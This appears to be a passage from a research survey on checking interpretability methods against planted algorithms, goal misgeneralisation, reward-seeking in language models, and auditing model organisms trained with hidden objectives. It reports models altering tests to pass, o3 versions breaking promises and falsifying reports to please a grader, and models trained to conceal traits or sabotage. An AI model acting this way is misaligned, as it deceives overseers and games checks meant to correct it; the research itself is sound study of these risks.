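For this program, the list has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input information, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Researchers therefore know what every number means. The network carries out the program, but another description of the network may pass the same intervention tests, as both formulas did for the XOR network.

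However, these networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. A method could do well by exploiting these properties, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a method could fail on compiled networks because it depends on features that only trained networks have.

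To make the networks more realistic, they trained a single matrix that squeezes the list of numbers into a smaller space, and kept all the other weights fixed. The training penalised differences from the original network's output at every layer. The network for counting `x` needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to perform essentially as well as before.

A network for sorting numbers did not keep its original structure when it was compressed. Its program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one to find that number's position in the sorted list, then moves it there. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It seems to store the position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position, as the original does.

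The compressed network may still count and then move, as the program does. But even this limited training made the compiler's labels for its activations inexact, so they can't be used to check a method that looks for a particular encoding.

### Comparing trained networks with graph algorithms

A compiled network can also serve as a standard for judging trained ones, as in the comparison by Saldyt and Kambhampati. One of their algorithms is Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node in a graph. At each step, every node *v* updates its estimate to

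*d*ᵥ = min(*d*ᵤ + *w*ᵤᵥ)

where the minimum is over its neighbours *u*, and *w*ᵤᵥ is the length of the edge between them. In the compiled version, each node stores its distance from the start, whether the algorithm has reached it, the previous node on its path and its own identity. Attention selects the neighbour that gives the shortest path.

The standard network design has no natural place to store these running distances, because edge lengths affect only the attention weights and not the values that nodes store. Saldyt and Kambhampati had to change the design to compile the algorithm faithfully. Yet trained networks with the standard design averaged about 87% accuracy on graphs larger than those in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the trained networks pass edge lengths through the attention weights or process them in the final decoding layers.

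They also tested whether training a network on the algorithm's intermediate states makes it follow the algorithm. The networks predicted these states well only for the first few steps. Average accuracy for Bellman-Ford was slightly higher without this training, at 90.1% compared with 87%, but the 87% figure combines several training settings, so the comparison is not clean. Adding the algorithm's steps to the training labels therefore did not reliably plant them in the network.

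Nerem and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger guarantee for one kind of graph network. They showed that the network must implement Bellman-Ford if it trains successfully on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs with a penalty on large weights. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) used this result to test a method for finding circuits of individual connections. The method estimates how much each connection affects the output, then joins the most important ones into complete paths from input to output.

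Among 18,240 connections, MINAR found the 10 that the theory predicts. This circuit had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the error to more than 21,000. But ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit, probably because the training penalty had shrunk the other weights. The test confirms that MINAR can find the correct circuit, but not that its more elaborate scores are necessary.

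He and colleagues then trained a network on a second task at the same time, which was to decide whether a node can be reached from the start within two steps. The intended algorithm was breadth-first search, and the input included a separate marker for it. The network scored 100% on test graphs of up to 200 nodes, although its training graphs had at most six.

The circuit showed that the network had not learned a separate breadth-first search. It reused the distance from the other task:

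reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × (internal value for distance)

A positive score means the node is reachable. Nodes the network has not reached keep a very large distance, so their scores are negative. The formula gives zero at an internal distance of about 9, which suggests that the network would wrongly reject a reachable node if the edges leading to it were long enough. The shortcut would then be correct for the kind of graph in the test set, but not for all graphs. This prediction comes from the formula alone, and the circuit by itself scored 98.3%, so other connections also contribute.

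Anyone scoring MINAR against the planted rule would count its discovery of the shortcut as an error, even though the network used that shortcut and had a perfect test score.

### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to combine a known algorithm with realistic weights. They started with a compiled network and matched each of its components, meaning its attention heads and feedforward layers, to a component of a new transformer. The new transformer had extra heads without a match. Its training combined three penalties:

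1. **Interchange.** Make matching interchange interventions in both networks. Penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled network's.
2. **Strictness.** Make the same kind of swap with an unmatched component of the new network. Penalise any change from the correct answer, because this component should not matter.
3. **Behaviour.** Run the new network normally and penalise wrong answers.

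An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had no strictness penalty, so it never tested the unmatched components. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2. Suppose one component computes 3*x* + 2, two others compute *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three. For *x* = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Copying the main component from a run with *x* = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as it should. But copying the component that computes *x* gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although that component should not affect the output. Strict interchange intervention training penalises that change.

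The benchmark has 86 networks, almost all based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main ones until every swap on the validation inputs had the intended effect. Networks trained without the strictness penalty often had unmatched components that affected the output. In networks trained with the penalty, swapping the activations of unmatched components or replacing them with averages had almost no effect. The weights were also much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are.

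Zeroing activations gave a different result. In one network, zeroing the median unmatched component changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that this "may indicate that InterpBench circuits are not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The strictness penalty allows an unmatched component to contribute a constant, as long as swaps don't change the answer. Zeroing the component removes this constant and can put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

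The answer key can also list components that do little. In one of the main networks, swapping a component in the key changed the output in about 0% of cases. A method that relies on swaps would probably leave that component out and score lower as a result. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on InterpBench, and between 72% and 81% of their errors were connections in the key that they missed. Some of those connections may have made no difference to the network, though the methods may well have missed important ones too.

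The constraints guarantee only that one matching works at the level of whole components for the swaps the researchers tested. Other algorithms, with a different matching, could also pass those swaps. The constraints also don't specify how a feedforward layer computes its result internally, so researchers can't use the key to judge an explanation of individual neurons.

### Scoring explanations of components

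InterpBench was designed to test methods that find circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, extended it to methods that explain what a circuit's components do. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 InterpBench circuits with a total of 163 components. They traced each component to the RASP variable it was trained to match, described the component's role and gave it one of five tags. In the program for counting `x`, for example, the component that detects an `x` is an "indicator" and the one that averages is an "aggregator".

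They tested language models as agents that examine a component, propose a role for it and run experiments to check the proposal. The agents received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. Two other language models scored the written answers, and the lower score counted.

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of role descriptions, from 0 to 1 | Tasks correctly identified |
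|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tags are an easier test than the descriptions. An agent that tagged every component as a "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got two-thirds of the tags right even though its descriptions were poor. An agent may also work out the task from the examples without understanding the circuit, as one person did when they found Casper's first rule from the outputs. The role descriptions are therefore the best measure here of whether an agent has explained the mechanism.

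Khan and colleagues left out the well-known name-completion circuit because a language model might remember its published explanation. They also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude correctly explained 8 of its 10 components, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Nobody planted an algorithm in this model, so the answer key comes from earlier researchers' analysis. If an agent disagrees with the key, either the agent or those researchers could be wrong.

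### What passing and failing are worth

Gupta and colleagues argue that passing planted tests is a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Their networks are tiny and perform one task each, so a method that can't find the right circuit there is unlikely to find it in a large language model. The tests can also reveal differences between methods that other comparisons miss. For example, ACDC finds circuits by removing connections and measuring the effect, while subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off. ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench, but earlier work, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not clearly separated the two.

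But the planting may have contributed to this result. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small. They suspect that training until every swap succeeded made them small. If so, a method could fail on InterpBench because of how the researchers planted the answer and still work on an ordinary network. Small gradients do not make every gradient-based method fail, though, since one did about as well as ACDC.

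A failure therefore counts most against a method when it occurs in both compiled and constrained networks, because the two are artificial in different ways. A pass means more if simple baselines fail the same test, but they did not fail on MINAR's Bellman-Ford circuit. Neither a pass nor a failure shows how a method would perform on a language model that does many tasks at once, or on one that researchers have fine-tuned to have a particular trait.

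Constrained training also limits which programs a benchmark can include. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to an InterpBench-style benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile. The remaining eight may be easier to learn and explain than the other 22.

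## Why rewarded behaviour does not show which objective was learned

The networks described so far mostly learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead. The network, here called an agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer's reward function takes the place of the known rule.

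An agent that collects nearly all the available reward may have learned a different objective from the one the reward function describes, because the two objectives can lead to the same actions in every training situation. Inferring an objective from reward therefore has the same weakness as inferring a rule from test scores.

An agent's weights determine its policy, but the policy need not come from an objective. An agent could find the cheese in a hundred mazes by following a stored list of turns for each maze, without representing cheese. It is still too easy to attribute an objective to such an agent. Every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other, just as a flexible enough alignment map fits almost any algorithm to a network. Attributing an objective to an agent is useful only if the objective is simpler than a list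 of the agent's actions and predicts what the agent does in new situations.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

Suppose an agent starts in state A. From A it can move to B or C, and from B it can move to C or back to A. The episode ends when it reaches C. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. The original reward function R gives 10 for moving from B to C, 3 for moving from A to C, and 0 for any other move.

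Potential-based shaping turns R into a new reward function R′. It gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With potentials of 5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, the rewards become:

| Move | R | γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
| A to C | 3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −2 |
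| B to C | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 | −5.5 |

R gives a positive reward only for reaching C, and R′ only for reaching B, yet both rank every route the same way. Under R, going through B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going straight to C is worth 3. Under R′, the same routes are worth 4 and −2. Going to B, back to A, to B again and then to C is worth 7.29 under R and 2.29 under R′. R′ always gives 5 less, which is the potential of the starting state. Each move adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next move subtracts it again, so only the starting state's potential is left in the total.

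Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind does not change which policies are optimal in any environment. They also proved that any other kind of added term changes them in at least one environment. Mistaking R′ for R therefore causes no errors in predicting what an optimal agent will do, much as a shortcut that is exact on every input causes no errors.

Other reward functions make the same behaviour optimal as R does only in a particular environment. If moving from A to C gave a reward of 8.5 instead of 3, the best route would still go through B. But if a longer corridor added one step between A and B, the route through B would be worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that gets 3 for the direct move would still go through B, while an agent that gets 8.5 would go straight to C.

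In 2000 Ng and Russell proved that, in a known environment with finitely many states, the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are exactly the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. In the example, one inequality is that the reward for the direct move is at most 9. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved how far other kinds of evidence can narrow down the reward function. Suppose an agent sometimes chooses worse actions, but chooses better ones more often according to a known formula. Its exact probabilities then show how much better one action is than another, which an optimal agent's choices do not. But these probabilities determine the reward function only up to potential-based shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering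 the average. For example, an action might lead to either of two rooms with equal probability. The agent behaves the same whether the first room gives a reward of 10 and the second gives 0, or both give 5. But if the first room becomes nine times as likely as the second, the action is worth 9 under one reward function and 5 under the other.

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy in the environment, and even that does not settle its reward function.

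Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in all training conditions. Suppose one of these is the intended objective, and pursuing the other would lead to much worse results by the intended standard in some new situation. If the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the other objective in that situation. The result shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some policies over others, so experiments are needed to find out which objectives agents tend to pursue.

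### Cheese that is always in the corner

Two papers from 2022, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, introduced the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner whether or not the cheese is there has learned a proxy goal.

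They classify each maze layout, or level, by whether it can distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of reaching the cheese. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese. This happens when the cheese is in the corner, so training on such levels never penalises a mouse for heading to the corner. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for reaching the corner is not best for reaching the cheese.

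A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to correct the mouse. If they make up 1% of training and returns range from 0 to 1, heading for the corner lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01, even if it never finds the cheese in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal. As with the faulty bit counter described earlier, a serious error has little effect on the average score if the inputs that reveal it are rare.

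Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training instead on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the levels where the cheese isn't where the mouse goes. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. This requires that designers can train on levels that distinguish the objectives and that the reward is correct on those levels.

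The experiments tested three training methods on the maze with cheese in the corner and on two other tasks. In the first of these, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the second, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, but the test levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in the basic training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0 and 100%. All the test levels came from the generator of distinguishing levels.

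| Training method | How it chooses levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Draws them at random from a fixed mix | Misgeneralised until the share reached about 10% for the corner and the keys, but only about 1% for the dish |
| Robust prioritised level replay | Keeps levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again | Learned to reach the cheese in the corner task with a share of 1% |
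| ACCEL | Also makes random edits to the levels it keeps | Avoided misgeneralisation at every positive share in all three tasks when it knew the exact regret |

The agents that misgeneralised under domain randomisation still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. They had therefore learned to navigate, but towards the proxy goal instead of the intended one.

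A program that solved each level computed the exact regret, but such a program would not be available for most real tasks. The alternative was to estimate the best possible return on a level from the highest return the agent had achieved on it. This worked badly for the keys and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high return on a distinguishing level by chance. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. If the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could find them only if its edits could create them.

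Abdel Sadek and colleagues also moved the cheese to 122 different positions in one maze. With better training methods or more distinguishing levels, the mouse reached the cheese in a larger proportion of these positions. Some agents therefore reached the cheese in some positions but not others, which fits neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" exactly.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

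A single objective can also poorly describe an agent trained in several stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent that always reaches the red cross might respond to its shape, its colour or both. Some agents then trained with another object in a second stage. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

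After training, each agent faced every pair of 24 objects, which makes 276 test environments. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. These predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure measures how well a ranking of objects describes an agent's choices, not how well the agent's training history predicts them.

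Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features from the first, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature's influence grew, and the second object's new feature gained less influence than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young built a simple model of how an agent's preferences develop, so that they could predict its choices from its training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until they add up to a fixed total, and some features gain value faster than others.

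For example, suppose the fixed total is 5 and crosses gain value four times as fast as other features. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the model's allowance for one feature affecting another:

| | Cross | Red | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is red, so red and ring share the remaining 4 equally. Without the first stage, each would have ended at 2.5. The agent now reaches the red ring reliably, but it would still choose a blue cross, with a value of 4, over a blue ring, with a value of 2. Its behaviour in the second stage does not show this preference, because that stage contains no crosses.

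The full model uses one set of 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, including some that trained with a second object that had no effect on the reward. It had the lowest prediction error in all four of Brown and Young's comparisons with several alternatives, including one in which they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so knowing the earlier training helps predict an agent's choices. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, although reversing the order could change an agent's preferences considerably.

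The training history therefore predicts much, but not all, of what these agents pursue. The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects the design of the image-processing network, so agents with a different design might have a different preference.

### Pursuing the task or pursuing the grader

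A language model might learn to get the grader's approval instead of learning the intended objective. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's label earn the same reward. The two predictions differ when code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

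More varied examples can correct a mouse that heads for the corner, but they may not correct a model that pursues the grader's approval. The grader determines the reward on every example, so a model that predicts the grader correctly gets the highest score. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours this model over one that does the task properly. Training on high-regret levels does not help if regret is calculated from the same grader's scores.

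Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
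2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without stating either preference.
4. Compare how often they use each style.

If *f* is a style, such as using double quotation marks, the basic measure is

(rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other authority does not) − (rate of *f* when the preferences are reversed)

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the other authority. The documents have to put the two in conflict because a model that serves its users might otherwise infer that the users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw models make this kind of inference in earlier versions of the experiment. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority.

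They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more strongly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences among the other three authorities changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

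Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep a promise. To finish a coding task, it had to use a tool that it had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

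A model that followed the leadership would show the opposite pattern, and a model firmly committed to honesty would keep its promise in both cases. The late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who saw only those runs might conclude that the model had learned to be honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

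Højmark and colleagues examined whether the later versions had absorbed the documents better or had more chances to recall them during longer reasoning, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the change. But the results come from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo may differ from o3 in this respect. The method may also have failed to detect the effect, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably.

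Højmark and colleagues found further evidence in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for code that passed automated tests. Redwood did not check how the code passed, and both models learned to alter the tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents did not mention altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than altering tests.

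A model that follows the grader could have any of several objectives. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid further changes to its weights, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and that they carry different risks. A model may also seek the grader's approval on only some kinds of task, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree on a particular set of tasks.

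### How training can spread a trait that it does not reward

A trait can become more common in training even if it is not part of the reward function. Suppose half of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the others. If training scaled the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the share that came from reasoning about the grader would rise from 50% to 60%.

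The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. Its main term is the covariance between a trait and success, which measures how much the two vary together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of an action's quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, although neither kind affected the reward.

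The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. A habit may work on only one kind of task, whereas reasoning about what earns reward can work on many. In the toy model, with diverse enough training, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. If real training behaves the same way, adding more kinds of task could remove narrow proxy goals, such as heading for the corner, but make reward-seeking more likely.

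Testing this requires a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies these pressures so researchers can compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words.

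## Language models trained to have a known hidden objective

Rewarded behaviour does not show which objective a language model has learned, so developers also audit their models by questioning them and examining their activations for signs of an unwanted objective. To test whether an audit works, researchers train a model to have an objective they already know. They call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species. They score the audit by whether it finds the objective, which assumes that the model learned it.

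Researchers plant a trait by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new examples. One method uses synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, but here the documents describe the model itself as having the trait. The other uses example conversations in which the assistant displays the trait. Many researchers then add concealment training, which teaches the model not to reveal the trait when asked, because a model that readily revealed it would be too easy to audit.

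### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, including scores the reward models give by mistake. A reward model scores responses during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The first stage used documents that described about 50 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Later stages trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

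Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). People can't repeat the test once they know the objective, so it yields only a few results. Researchers have since used AI agents for auditing because they can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. One agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

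### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is a larger set of models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B using either 40,000 documents or 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then applied either a milder or a stricter form of concealment training, which produced 56 models.

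The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then named ten behaviours that the model might have. Another language model judged whether any of the ten matched the planted one. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
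|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Replies after a change to the activations meant to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

How a model was trained affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the stricter kind. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stricter concealment training.

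These figures are only hit rates. They don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. That is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had no concealment training.

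### Whether the behaviour appears

Fine-tuning could establish any of four things: that the behaviour appears, that it appears only where intended, that the model pursues an objective rather than a set of habits, or that the model believes what it was taught. Nearly every study measures whether the behaviour appears. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave each of their 56 models 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more than the original Llama did.

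Being above the original model is a low bar, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher one. They checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using two criteria that they had registered in advance:

1. The model shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to trigger prompts, which are prompts that should bring it out.
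2. The model's rate exceeds that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

Seven models passed. The six that failed had been trained to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russia, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, or hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

A model can fail these criteria and still have the trait. If the original model already flattered users in 85% of its responses, even a model that always flattered them would be only 15 points ahead. The judge might also miss a subtle bias, or the bias might appear only on other prompts. The failures show only that the behaviour was not clear enough on those prompts to serve as a reliable answer key.

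Kane and colleagues needed a reliable answer key because they were testing a new way to detect hidden behaviours. The method retrains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model learns it. It distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen, but those seven had the clearest behaviours. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

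### Whether it appears only where intended

A model that gives every patient a low dose of medicine would pass a test for prescribing low doses to Asian patients. So in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measure how often the model gives the biased answer when the trigger is present, here a patient's being Asian, and how often it gives that answer to the same kind of question without the trigger. If the bias was planted successfully, the first rate is high and the second is low. Bench-Capon revealed the flaws in his welfare networks in a similar way, by varying one condition while the others were met.

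*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether trained behaviours leaked into unrelated prompts. It planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average, and none did so more than 1% of the time. *AuditBench* has no comparable figure because it measured each behaviour only in scenarios that should produce it.

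### An objective or a set of habits

A model that learned a separate habit for each of the reward model's dozens of biases could behave in training exactly like a model that seeks high scores. Marks and colleagues therefore left five of the biases described in the documents out of the later training stages. Habits learned from examples would not extend to those five, but an objective of pleasing reward models would.

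Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated this test on two versions of their replica. They trained the first on pairs of responses to favour the one that exploited more biases. After this training, it exploited both the practised biases and the five held-out ones more often. They trained the second only on high-scoring responses. It also exploited the practised biases more often, but it exploited the held-out ones less often than before. An auditor who tested only the practised biases could have concluded that both versions had the same objective. The researchers suspect that their filter kept some responses that did not exploit a held-out bias when they could have, and that the second version learned to copy this.

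A model could also succeed on the held-out biases by following a simpler rule, which is to do whatever the documents described. To distinguish this rule from a general objective of seeking high scores, the researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that seeks high scores should adopt the preference more often when the article attributes it to reward models. In the original Claude model, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replica it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for a general objective is therefore better for the original than for the replica, but many objectives could fit even the original's behaviour, just as many reward functions can fit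 the same behaviour.

One feature, a pattern that a separate tool had extracted from Llama's activations, was active in the replica both when it exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents about them. A common mechanism would explain this. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not report changing the feature to see whether the replica's behaviour changed.

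### What else the training changes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that make an audit easier or harder. Wang and colleagues therefore propose three validity criteria for a planted model:

- **Installation.** The model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Capability.** The model keeps the original's general knowledge, expertise and quality of conversation.
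- **Naturalness.** A judge can't easily tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and its activations on unrelated text don't give away the subject of the training.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier studies, all of which reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none of which fully reported conversational ability. For the auditing game and *AuditBench*, they found only measurements of how often the behaviour appeared. *AuditBench* does include some spot checks, in which three models kept about 95% of the original model's score on instruction-following tests.

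Wang and colleagues also suggest repairing damage by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In one model with a planted bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, moving 20% of the way back to the original left the bias about as strong as before. Moving further back continued to restore medical accuracy, but after 40% the bias was too weak to meet their threshold.

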